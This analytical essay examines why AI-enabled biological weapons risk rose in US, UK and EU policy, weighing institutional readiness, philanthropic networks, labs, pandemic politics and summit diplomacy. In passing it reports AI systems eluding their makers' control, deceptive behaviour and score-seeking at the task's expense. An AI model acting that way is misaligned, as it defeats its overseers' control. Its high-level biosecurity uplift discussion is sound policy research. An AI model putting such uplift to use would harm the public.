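# Why AI biological risk became prominent in US, UK and EU policy: the rival explanations

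## What has to be explained

AI biological risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems help someone make or use a biological weapon, meaning a virus, bacterium or toxin released deliberately to cause disease. Governments worried about biological weapons long before they worried about AI, and most states have renounced them under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each named AI biological risk in official texts on AI, often as part of a wider category that officials call CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They attached different duties to it at different times, and gave it different weight relative to other possible harms from AI, such as discrimination, fraud and cyberattack.

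Official documents from 2022 gave little sign that AI biological risk would become prominent in policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a British policy paper of July 2022 that asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". Sixteen months later, the United Kingdom hosted an international summit where the misuse of AI, including biological misuse, was one of the main themes.

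### Chatbots and design tools

A common way of dividing the risk comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) by Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford. The paper separates large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, from biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI systems that learn from biological data and help design new proteins or other biological agents.

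Chatbots matter mainly because they could help novices. A chatbot can explain a hard subject at the user's level, combine scattered sources and help find out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks the cult lacked know-how more than published instructions, and that an AI laboratory assistant might have supplied some of it. This is conjecture, but AI's ability to give such help has grown since he made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence, cites a study in which one OpenAI model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. According to the same survey, some experts object that a novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and practised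 technique. Studies of uplift (the extra success a person has at a harmful task with AI, compared with the internet alone) have given mixed results.

Design tools raise a different worry, about people who are already skilled, including scientists who work for states. Sandbrink argues that such tools could make possible an agent worse than anything in nature, whereas a chatbot mostly widens access to what exists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, counts 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Researchers have used one model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. According to a University of Cambridge summary of a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, current or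 near-term tools can design biomolecules such as toxins, and the Academies considered changing known pathogens and designing new viruses as separate questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that a design on a computer harms nobody until somebody makes it, and that people could already cause biological harm without AI.

The distinction also matters politically, because it affects whom a government has to deal with. Concern about chatbots involves a handful of companies, while concern about design tools involves universities and firms in dozens of countries, many of which give their software away, as well as the suppliers who make DNA to order. The form of the risk that a government chose to regulate therefore suggests, but does not prove, whose advice it was taking.

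### Timing and salience

Timing means when a government first named AI biological risk and when it first acted on it. Salience means how much weight a government gave the risk compared with other AI risks, as shown by legal duties, staff, money and the order in which it listed the risks.

Most of the dates below come from a few texts and events: the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House, President Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the declaration governments agreed there, the EU's AI Act, and the Code of Practice that details the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

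| | First official naming | First dedicated duty or body | Rank among AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | By July 2023: voluntary commitments | October 2023: reporting duty for models trained on biological data | July 2023: first in the list of dangers to test for. June 2026: cybersecurity first |
| UK | By November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | 2023: Frontier AI Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | November 2023: part of misuse, first of four summit themes |
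| EU | By November 2023: Bletchley Declaration, as signatory. June 2024: AI Act | August 2025: duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk | June 2024: in a recital only. July 2025: first of four in the Code of Practice, as CBRN |

"By" marks the latest possible date of a first mention, because a less prominent document may contain an earlier passing one. The British bodies and the European duties cover several dangers, including biological ones.

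The three governments differ less in when they first mentioned biology than in when they imposed duties. By November 2023, all three had endorsed a text that mentions it. The American and British entries are only a few months apart, and the starting dates are uncertain, so little can be concluded from their order. The American reporting duty came about 21 months before the European ones, which is a real gap, but it had ended by the time they began. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks the order as defunct.

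Salience is harder to measure, and order of mention is the weakest measure of it. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July commitments, "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" come first in the list of dangers that companies promise to test for. An accompanying fact sheet placed biosecurity and cybersecurity among "the most significant sources of AI risks", according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Three months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) began its list of harms with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and put national security last. Order of mention alone would suggest that the Biden administration had lost interest in weapons between the two documents.

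The operative part of the order suggests the opposite. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the order as sprawling and specific on only a few issues, including biosecurity. Companies had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations, a figure given in *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*. The general threshold was a thousand times higher.

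Counting words would have missed this. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped the most central terms in AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their American texts include the executive order, yet the five best-connected terms are risk, AI, right, privacy and automated system, none of which is biological. *Regulating AI* (2026), which counts the risks that committees in American states discuss, treats such frequencies as "only a rough proxy of attention", which seems right.

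A government's funding and staffing can also be at odds with what it says. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Council on Strategic Risks, a security-policy think tank, had compared the Trump administration's statements on biosecurity with its latest budget request and found that the proposed funding did not match the rhetoric. When measures of salience disagree, duties, staff and money should get more weight than statements, because a government pays for them.

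### The rival explanations

Five explanations compete to account for this record, and each can work alone or alongside others.

- Institutional readiness: governments take up the threats for which they already have offices, experts, security clearances and budgets, and biological weapons had all of these before ChatGPT existed. If this is right, the governments with the strongest biodefence offices should have moved first, and through those offices.
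- Philanthropy-funded networks: foundations that worry about catastrophic risk, chiefly Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for think tanks, fellowships and researchers who brought the subject into government. Attention should then be greatest where these people held posts or had the ear of those who did.
- Frontier labs: the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned officials about their own products and gave them access to tests. Official texts should then borrow the companies' categories, and concentrate on chatbots.
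- Pandemic politics: Covid-19, and the quarrel over whether the virus came from a laboratory, left politicians and voters readier to believe in an engineered outbreak. Concern should then vary with the local politics of the pandemic, partisan turns included.
- Summit diplomacy: states that agree on little else about AI can agree that nobody should build biological weapons with it, and so the subject moved to the front of joint declarations. The common wording should then appear between governments first and in domestic policy afterwards.

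The sixth and simplest account, which serves as the baseline, is that AI made biological weapons more dangerous and governments noticed and responded. If so, official attention should follow the evidence, regardless of who was lobbying at the time.

The baseline is defensible, because a government need not wait for proof when the possible harm is a pandemic. In 2023 Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" but thought it prudent to prepare for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 several major developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. But that evidence arrived after the first official steps, so it cannot have caused them. The case for the baseline has to rest on what officials knew, or reasonably feared, in 2023.

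The accounts also share much of their evidence. Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctoral research, which fits the network account, but a foundation that correctly spotted a danger early would have funded the same work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) records that Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to test whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons, and that Gryphon's executive chair described the work in a letter to Senator Chuck Schumer. A company might do this to steer policy or simply because it was worried. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces policy attention to a flurry of media reports that often featured the heads of think tanks and AI companies, which combines two of the explanations.

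Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts with a claim to policy-relevant knowledge. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists access to decision-makers and an early or technical stage of policy among the conditions for such a community's influence. Officials, company scientists and foundation-funded researchers can all belong to the same community, which makes it hard to separate one explanation from another.

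### What a shared cause can explain

Some of the likely causes were common to the US, UK and EU. All three had been through Covid-19, and ChatGPT reached them in the same weeks. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes how organisations concerned with frontier AI saw a policy window open after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it. ChatGPT's release helps to explain why so much more happened in 2023 than in 2021.

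A cause that was equally strong in all three places cannot alone explain why the three governments then did different things. This problem is greatest for the baseline, since a pandemic would spread between Britain and the EU, and officials in Brussels could read the same studies as officials in London. A defender of the baseline can reply that governments with the same facts have different legal powers or different habits of precaution. That may well be true, but then those powers and habits explain why the governments acted differently.

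Purely local causes, by contrast, such as a well-staffed office in Washington, do not explain why London and Brussels took up the subject within about a year. A satisfactory account therefore needs shared causes to explain the timing and local causes to explain the form policy took in each place. Some causes are both shared and local, because they were present everywhere but stronger in some places than others. For instance, the leading AI companies sell on both sides of the Atlantic, but most have their headquarters in the United States, and DeepMind began in London.

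### Testing explanations on three cases

Comparing outcomes across the three governments cannot separate the five explanations, because there are too few cases. If each explanation either applies or does not apply in a given case, there are 32 possible combinations, and we can observe at most three. The cases are also not independent, since the three governments met at Bletchley Park and read each other's drafts. The explanations have to be tested within each case, using dates, drafts, appointments and budgets, a method that political scientists call process tracing.

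The most useful evidence comes from two kinds of test, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. An account must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. For example, if a think tank shaped a clause, its staff must have reached the drafters before the drafters finished. If they came later, that account of the clause is very doubtful. Passing is only weak support, since plenty of people with no influence also hold early meetings. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an account, but failing one barely weakens it. A drafting record that shows officials copying a clause from an outside paper would be hard to explain in any other way, but such records seldom become public, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against copying.

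After a finding, the odds of one account against another equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of the finding if the first account is true and divided by its probability if the second is true.

This example uses a real finding but invented probabilities. In October 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, claimed at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action that the White House would issue the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND is a large policy research organisation that received money from Open Philanthropy. If the network account is true, a remark like this is likely, with a probability of 0.8. If biodefence offices were the real cause, the remark is less likely, with a probability of 0.4, but not strange,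 since heads of think tanks like to tell their staff that the work matters. The finding therefore doubles the odds of the network account against its rival (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). If these are the only two explanations, someone who began at even odds (50%) moves to two to one (67%) in favour of the network account. Someone who began at one to four (20%) moves to one to two (33%) and still favours the rival.

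The same arithmetic applies to both tests. Suppose an early meeting has a probability of 0.95 under one account and 0.5 under another. Finding that the meeting took place multiplies the odds in favor of the first account by 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. Establishing that it didn't multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. Now suppose a copied clause has a probability of 0.1 under the first account and 0.01 under the second. Finding one multiplies the odds by 10, while a search that finds none lowers them by only about 9%.

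This can go wrong in two ways. Findings can be multiplied together only when they are independent, and a second newspaper story about Matheny's remark would add almost nothing to the first. The percentages also treat the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a foundation-funded researcher may get a hearing because there is a biodefence office to give one. It is often more sensible to ask which explanation fits which decision than to look for one that fits them all.

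No published study appears to have made such a comparison for biology in these three places. Guo and Zhang come closest. They explain differences between the EU, the United States and China by institutional logics, the settled habits through which a bureaucracy turns a vague threat into routine work, but they leave out the United Kingdom and treat AI as a whole. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) covers the same three powers and sorts the risks named in their policies, but does not explain how those risks came to be included. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examine what turned AI into a security issue, but only in the United States and from 25 speech acts. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, examine a similar question in American debates about risky virus research. Any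 comparison of the rival explanations therefore has to draw on separate literatures on AI policy, biosecurity, lobbying and diplomacy, and the probabilities it uses are judgements that another reader could reasonably set differently.

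## The explanation from institutional readiness

According to the readiness explanation, AI biological risk became prominent because governments already had biodefence officials who could take it up at once, while many other AI risks had no office responsible for them. This explanation depends only on governments finding some threats easier to handle than others. It could be true even if nobody lobbied and AI were no more dangerous in biology than in other fields.

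### How an office takes up a new risk

Officials first have to recognise the risk, and they do so in terms they already use. Those who work on biological threats routinely ask who might want a pathogen, what that person would need to know and where the attempt would probably fail. They can ask the same questions about a chatbot that explains virology, although some of the answers change. They can therefore treat it as a worsening of an old threat, without debating whether AI is a security matter.

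The next step is to judge how serious the risk is, which requires knowledge of real weapons programmes, some of it classified. A biodefence office has scientists with security clearances, whereas an AI company usually has to bring them in from outside.

The office then acts on the judgement. It already has a plan, contractors, laboratories and a budget, and its head can often extend these to cover AI without a new law. Once there is a post to fill or a yearly report to write, the subject stays on the agenda unless somebody decides to remove it, so it can outlast a minister's interest.

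A less flattering version of this explanation is that officials want their offices to grow, or at least survive, and a new threat helps justify a budget. The 2018 law that created the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, set it to expire after five years, so in 2023 its staff had a practical reason to show that the country needed them. Sincere alarm and self-interest would produce much the same documents, and the readiness explanation is consistent with either.

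Governments were less prepared for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, than for biological risk. In 2022 no established agency in the three governments had the job of preventing loss of control. There was no official list of dangerous cases, no laboratory with decades of relevant work and no budget to extend. An official who worried about it would have had to persuade colleagues that the problem was real, and then that someone should be responsible for it. If readiness matters, biology should have received more staff and firmer deadlines than loss of control, even from people who took both seriously.

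### Biodefence before 2023

The three governments entered 2023 with very different equipment.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | White House biodefence staff | Cabinet Office | European Commission, for health emergencies |
| Weapons science | Energy Department, Homeland Security and military laboratories | Defence laboratory at Porton Down | Member states' own laboratories |
| Health emergencies | Department of Health and Human Services | UK Health Security Agency | HERA, and a disease-control agency in Stockholm |
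| Rules on dangerous pathogens | Federal list of "select agents" | Home Office controls on laboratories | Mostly national law, with common export controls |

The American establishment was the largest and the most scattered. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had a directorate for global health security and biodefence. President Trump's first administration merged it into another directorate in 2018, and President Biden restored it in 2021. The Energy Department owned 17 national laboratories, several of which studied both pathogens and nuclear weapons. The health department paid for most of the civilian research and kept the national stockpile of medicines.

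These bodies came with detailed rules. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the select agents list, and about 150 items once export controls are included. It also quotes the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, in which the first Trump administration promised measures to "impede misuse of life sciences and biotechnology". An American official who read about AI and biology in 2023 could therefore place the risk in an existing policy category and check it against a list of regulated pathogens and toxins.

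Britain had fewer and smaller institutions. Scientists at Porton Down have worked on chemical weapons since the First World War and on biological ones since the Second, and today they work on defence against both. The UK Health Security Agency dates only from 2021, when ministers reorganised public health after the first waves of Covid-19. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, coordinated planning for emergencies. In 2018 the government published a national biological security strategy, which several departments shared and the Home Office's security minister introduced. Britain has since spent more. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the newer strategy of 2023, includes £580 million for Porton Down. Ministers announced that money after 2023, so it can't explain the concern in that year and may partly be a result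 of it.

The EU's main body was HERA, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, which the European Commission set up in September 2021 as one of its own departments. HERA had about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, so it did not lack money. Its officials also considered deliberate attacks. In July 2022 they named three priority health threats: pandemic viruses, antibiotic resistance, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. But HERA's job is to predict which vaccines, medicines and protective equipment Europe will need, fund their development and stockpile them. It has no weapons laboratory or intelligence service.

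The EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone, and the member states keep their weapons expertise to themselves. In a recent case, the UK government reports that Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands together identified the toxin epibatidine in samples taken from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The four EU members in that group acted as national governments. A Commission official who wanted to know in 2023 whether a chatbot's answer would help a weapon-maker would have had to ask a national government, which might not have been free to reply.

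### What the account predicts

The readiness explanation predicts that the United States would start early, with biodefence officials in the lead and biology prominent in the security agencies' work. If the size of the biodefence establishment is what counts, Britain should come second, well behind the United States. The EU should be slow to act, and when it did, HERA's habits would have led it to favour better vaccines and detection over controls on AI models.

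The explanation makes two further predictions for the US, UK and EU. AI risks that fall under a long-established office should receive more staff and firmer tasks than risks that have no such office. Work on biological risk should also survive a change of government better than most AI policy does, because the civil servants and laboratories doing it remain after the politicians who assigned it have left.

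The broad ranking fits the dates, since an American reporting duty came in October 2023 and European duties followed only in August 2025. The content of the European duties fits less well. The code listed CBRN first among four systemic risks even though Europe had no strong biodefence office to push for this, and the process that produced the code was run by the Commission's new AI Office, not by HERA.

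### The Homeland Security report

The clearest American example of an existing office taking up AI is a report on AI and CBRN that the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished in April 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes its central warning, that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office thought that access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for an attacker, though remotely operated laboratories might lower it. The office also worried about gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security, which AI could make more serious. Officials therefore described AI as aggravating problems they already had, which closely matches the first step of the mechanism.

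FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists proposals to add AI to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy and to three existing presidential memorandums on security. The DHS office behind them also suggested CBRN training for people who test AI models, if they passed background checks or held clearances. It noted that companies had "inconsistent access" to expertise on these threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

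None of the recommendations was binding, but a department spokesperson quoted by Defense One said the office would build AI into its threat assessments, planning and purchasing, including what it buys for state and local authorities. Most of this is routine administration, which, according to the readiness explanation, keeps a subject on the policy agenda.

The Homeland Security report is much weaker evidence about how the subject first became prominent. Biden commissioned it in his executive order of October 2023. Companies had already promised the White House that they would test for biological risks, and Callahan cited those promises when explaining the work. So this office was carrying out a priority that somebody else had set. Biodefence officials inside the White House may have set it, in which case the explanation could still hold, but the report cannot show that they did.

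### Who got which risk

A year after the executive order, Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of advanced AI models among agencies (text at the American Presidency Project). The memorandum is close to a natural experiment for the readiness explanation because it covers several risks in one document.

| Risk | Agencies with a specific task | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
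| Cyberattack | National Security Agency | 120 days, for classified testing |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | 120 days, for a testing capability |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security, US AI Safety Institute | 210 days, for a roadmap to classified tests |
| AI acting harmfully on its own | US AI Safety Institute | 180 days, for voluntary tests that also covered cyberattack and biology |

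Only loss of control went to the US AI Safety Institute alone, which was then about a year old. Cyber, nuclear and biological risks each went to at least one agency with long experience of them. For biology, Biden also asked officials to write guidance on computer-based research within 540 days, drawing on the government's existing policy for risky experiments with pathogens. No equivalent policy existed for loss of control.

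This finding favours the readiness account over the network account, at least slightly. People in the foundation-funded network worried about loss of control as well as biology, so if their preferences alone had decided policy, one would expect it to have treated the two risks more equally. A defender of the network account can answer that the network pressed hardest on whichever danger officials would accept. A defender of the baseline account would say that in 2024 the evidence was better for biological risk than for loss of control.

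The second reply has become harder to maintain. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), mentions "alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control" before September 2026. Yet at the end of that month, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams at the institute, which has changed its name twice and is now called CAISSI. One team works on chemistry and biology and another on cyber. None lists loss of control as its subject, although an agent security team studies some related problems, such as systems that pursue a high score at the expense of the task. The institute is small and may reorganise, so its list of teams is limited evidence.

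The memorandum gave nuclear weapons a faster and more detailed programme than biology, as the readiness explanation predicts. Nuclear weapons had the strongest institutions of all, with a dedicated agency inside the Energy Department and their own secrecy law. But nuclear risk from AI has never been as prominent in public as biological risk. Readiness may explain why biological risk became more prominent than loss of control, but not why it became more prominent than nuclear risk. The scarcity of nuclear material or the memory of Covid-19 might explain that.

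Biology was slower partly because the tests are sensitive. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) lists, among the memorandum's biological tasks, making sure that nobody mistakes the evaluations for the development of offensive weapons, which international law forbids. Another reason was that several agencies could claim responsibility for the work. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the department as coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government. Lawfare, a website on national security law, implied that Homeland Security was responsible. The memorandum's text partly supports both readings.

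### TRAINS

In practice, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) dealt with these overlapping claims. The US AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks jointly. Biology was one of several subjects, along with nuclear security, cyberattack, infrastructure and conventional weapons.

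TRAINS is good evidence about why the subject lasted, but it cannot explain why the subject arose, because it began 16 months after the companies' promises to the White House. It survived the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. According to NIST (2026), the agreements the institute signed with AI companies that month support testing in classified settings, and companies frequently hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out what a model is able to do even where it would normally refuse.

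Other parts of the existing system also survived. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that Trump's plan of July 2025 kept the testing of leading models for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in biology. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that officials reorganised a large consortium of companies and universities that advises on AI measurement, and made chemical and biological security one of its six task groups.

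The American offices have kept a formal place for biology through a period hostile to AI regulation, but they have been less successful at keeping it funded. CSIS criticised the administration for proposing to cut the budgets of the bodies its plan relied on. By November 2026, according to ABC News, CAISSI had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. The administration has also cut White House biodefence staff.

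### Britain moved early with less

The United Kingdom is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it was in some respects faster than the United States despite having a much smaller biodefence establishment. If offices cause attention, the country with more of them should give the subject more attention, and sooner. Computer Weekly dates the announcement of the UK's £100 million AI taskforce to April 2023, before the White House had obtained its promises from the companies.

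The early history of the taskforce further weakens the explanation from readiness. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the £100 million was originally meant to help the country adopt safe AI, which is an economic aim as much as a security one. The department that housed the taskforce also had little capacity. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, remembers finding one AI researcher there when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later he had more than 30 technical researchers, who were testing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. He built this capacity almost from nothing, whereas the explanation requires it to have existed already.

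Defenders of the account reply that readiness depends not on size but on how quickly a person who sees a risk can reach someone able to act on it, and how quickly that second person can call on secret expertise. A British prime minister can set up a taskforce, appoint a chair who reports to him and give it access to the intelligence agencies without new legislation. An American official who wanted to do the same would have to win the support of several departments, each with its own laboratories and its own committee in Congress.

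There is decent evidence of that access. In September 2023 the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce warned in its first progress report that AI better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". It also announced an advisory board spanning AI research and national security. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists among the board's members Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Keast-Butler and the deputy adviser were still on the board in May 2024. In October 2023 the prime minister also published an assessment of AI risks to which the intelligence agencies had contributed.

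But these were general security officials. GCHQ specialises in interception and cyber security, and none of the three ran a biodefence body. Nobody on techUK's list came from Porton Down or the UK Health Security Agency. Their presence helps to explain why the taskforce treated AI as a security problem, but does less to explain why biology was near the top of its concerns. It is also unclear whether the board or the warning came first, since both appeared in the same document. For readiness to pass a hoop test here, biodefence officials must have reached the taskforce before it settled on biology, and the published record does not show whether they did.

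Britain was also less centralised than the reply suggests. The UK government's progress report divides its fifteen biological security objectives among nine departments and other bodies, and the Cabinet Office leads on only four. By 2026 the old and new parts of this system were working together. Officials planned to use AISI's findings on biology in their policy on biological risks, and British diplomats had taken papers on AI to the Australia Group, an informal club of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. These links plausibly show institutional readiness having an effect, but this was the situation three years after the events in question.

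The more serious objection to the reply is that it can make the explanation impossible to refute. If a big establishment explains early action in Washington and a small but nimble one explains it in London, almost any government would qualify. The EU case partly answers this objection. HERA had money and a mandate that covered deliberate attacks, but its officials had neither a weapons laboratory nor easy access to secret intelligence, and the EU was the last of the three to act. Access to experts with security clearances therefore seems more important than the budget of a health-emergency body. But one case cannot settle this, particularly since the EU also makes law differently from the other two.

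On this narrower version, Britain was ready because its leaders could assemble expertise quickly, much of it from outside government. Hogarth (2023) reported in late October that the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cyber security and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Deceptive behaviour is a loss-of-control risk, and it was included in the programme even though no long-standing Whitehall office covered loss of control. If outsiders could put that on the agenda, they could have done the same for biology, so it matters who they were and who paid for their work.

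## The explanation from philanthropy-funded networks

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce worked with outside groups in 2023, including the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that had organised a public letter about the "risk of extinction from AI". Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

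The network explanation is that cases like this were typical. When ChatGPT created a sudden demand for advice, governments turned to the people who were available. Foundations had been funding many of them for years, and many already feared an engineered pandemic.

### A funder with two worries

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find how their money and time can do the most good. Many of them give priority to disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, including engineered pandemics and disasters caused by advanced AI, because even a small reduction in the chance of one could save a great many lives. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is closely aligned with the movement. It groups its biosecurity and AI grants together as work on global catastrophic risks.

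In 2022, a public-health or defence specialist had little professional reason to follow AI research, but a biosecurity researcher in this network was likely to know people who followed it full-time. Some members would therefore study how AI might affect biological weapons, as Sandbrink did at Oxford, and would have papers ready when a minister or senator asked about the subject. This could happen without anyone planning it, because one funder chose people for both subjects.

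Such a network is an epistemic community if its experts also agree on certain things. According to *Activism by the AI Community*, whose author worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, members share beliefs about what causes what, principles, standards of evidence and a policy project. The paper takes from the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross five conditions under which these communities tend to persuade governments:

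- The issue is uncertain and salient.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field is coherent, meaning that it has respected data and a technical subject, and that the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act at an early or technical stage of policy.
- They are more credible and more united than their competitors.

AI biological risk met most of these conditions in 2023. It was new and frightening, few politicians had taken a position on it, and the experts' aims fitted the existing ban on biological weapons. It was weakest on data, because hardly anyone had measured whether a chatbot gave a would-be attacker any extra help.

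### The American grants

Open Philanthropy spent heavily in Washington, and much of the money came early. The table lists the main grants, with amounts from the funders' own pages.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch of the think tank, with AI and security as its first subject |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support, particularly for AI and security |
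| January 2022 | Technology policy fellows | $2.9 million | AI and biosecurity policy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and research on emerging technology |
| May 2023 | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, a China centre and emerging technology |

Some of these sums differ from those in the press, though the differences don't affect the order of events. Politico and Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya (*CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*), both put CSET's 2021 grant at $42 million. Open Philanthropy lists $38.92 million in August 2021 and a separate $8 million that January. Politico also reported a $10 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which it dated to May 2023. Open Philanthropy lists that gift as $14 million, perhaps because it added to the gift later.

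The grants to RAND continued. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their gifts, gave RAND $39.3 million in nine grants in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings.

The stated purposes of the grants support the network explanation less well than their sizes do. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that when it launched CSET, it worried most about accidents, arms races and officials who confused technological superiority with security. It profiled seven members of the founding team besides Jason Matheny, the director, and none was a biosecurity specialist. It also listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten Washington into regulating AI, at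 least in 2019.

Biosecurity money mostly went through separate grants from AI money. Open Philanthropy had supported another Georgetown centre, which studies global health and deliberate outbreaks, in 2018, and gave it $1.2 million more in February 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security — General Support (February 2020)*. RAND's 2023 gifts were also separate. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's work on AI governance, recommended the $5.5 million gift. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its work on biosecurity, recommended the other, and its description does not mention AI. Critics tend to add the two gifts together, which gives the total funding for people who could have worked on AI and biology, not the funding for work on that subject.

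### The Horizon fellows

The 2022 fellowship is the exception because it covered AI and biosecurity from the start. It became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them while they work in government or at a think tank for a year or two. A 1970 US law lets non-profits pay for staff this way.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, traced the idea to his time at CSET. He kept meeting people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and there were few programmes he could send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project until he could set up his own organisation.

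Open Philanthropy lists 15 fellows in the first group. Ten went to think tanks, including two each at Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Three joined federal departments or agencies. One went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and one to a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

Politico found more fellows in the Senate by October 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Only Heinrich's fellow appears in the 2022 list, so the other three placements rest on Politico's reporting. None of the offices Politico quoted denied them.

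This was remarkable access for an organisation about a year old. But among the four senators' fellows, only Young's specialised in biosecurity. That fellow mostly helped with Young's work on a national commission on biotechnology, and Young's spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". A fellow at the health department, another possible route to influence on biosecurity, helped to run the programme that sent Americans free Covid tests and masks.

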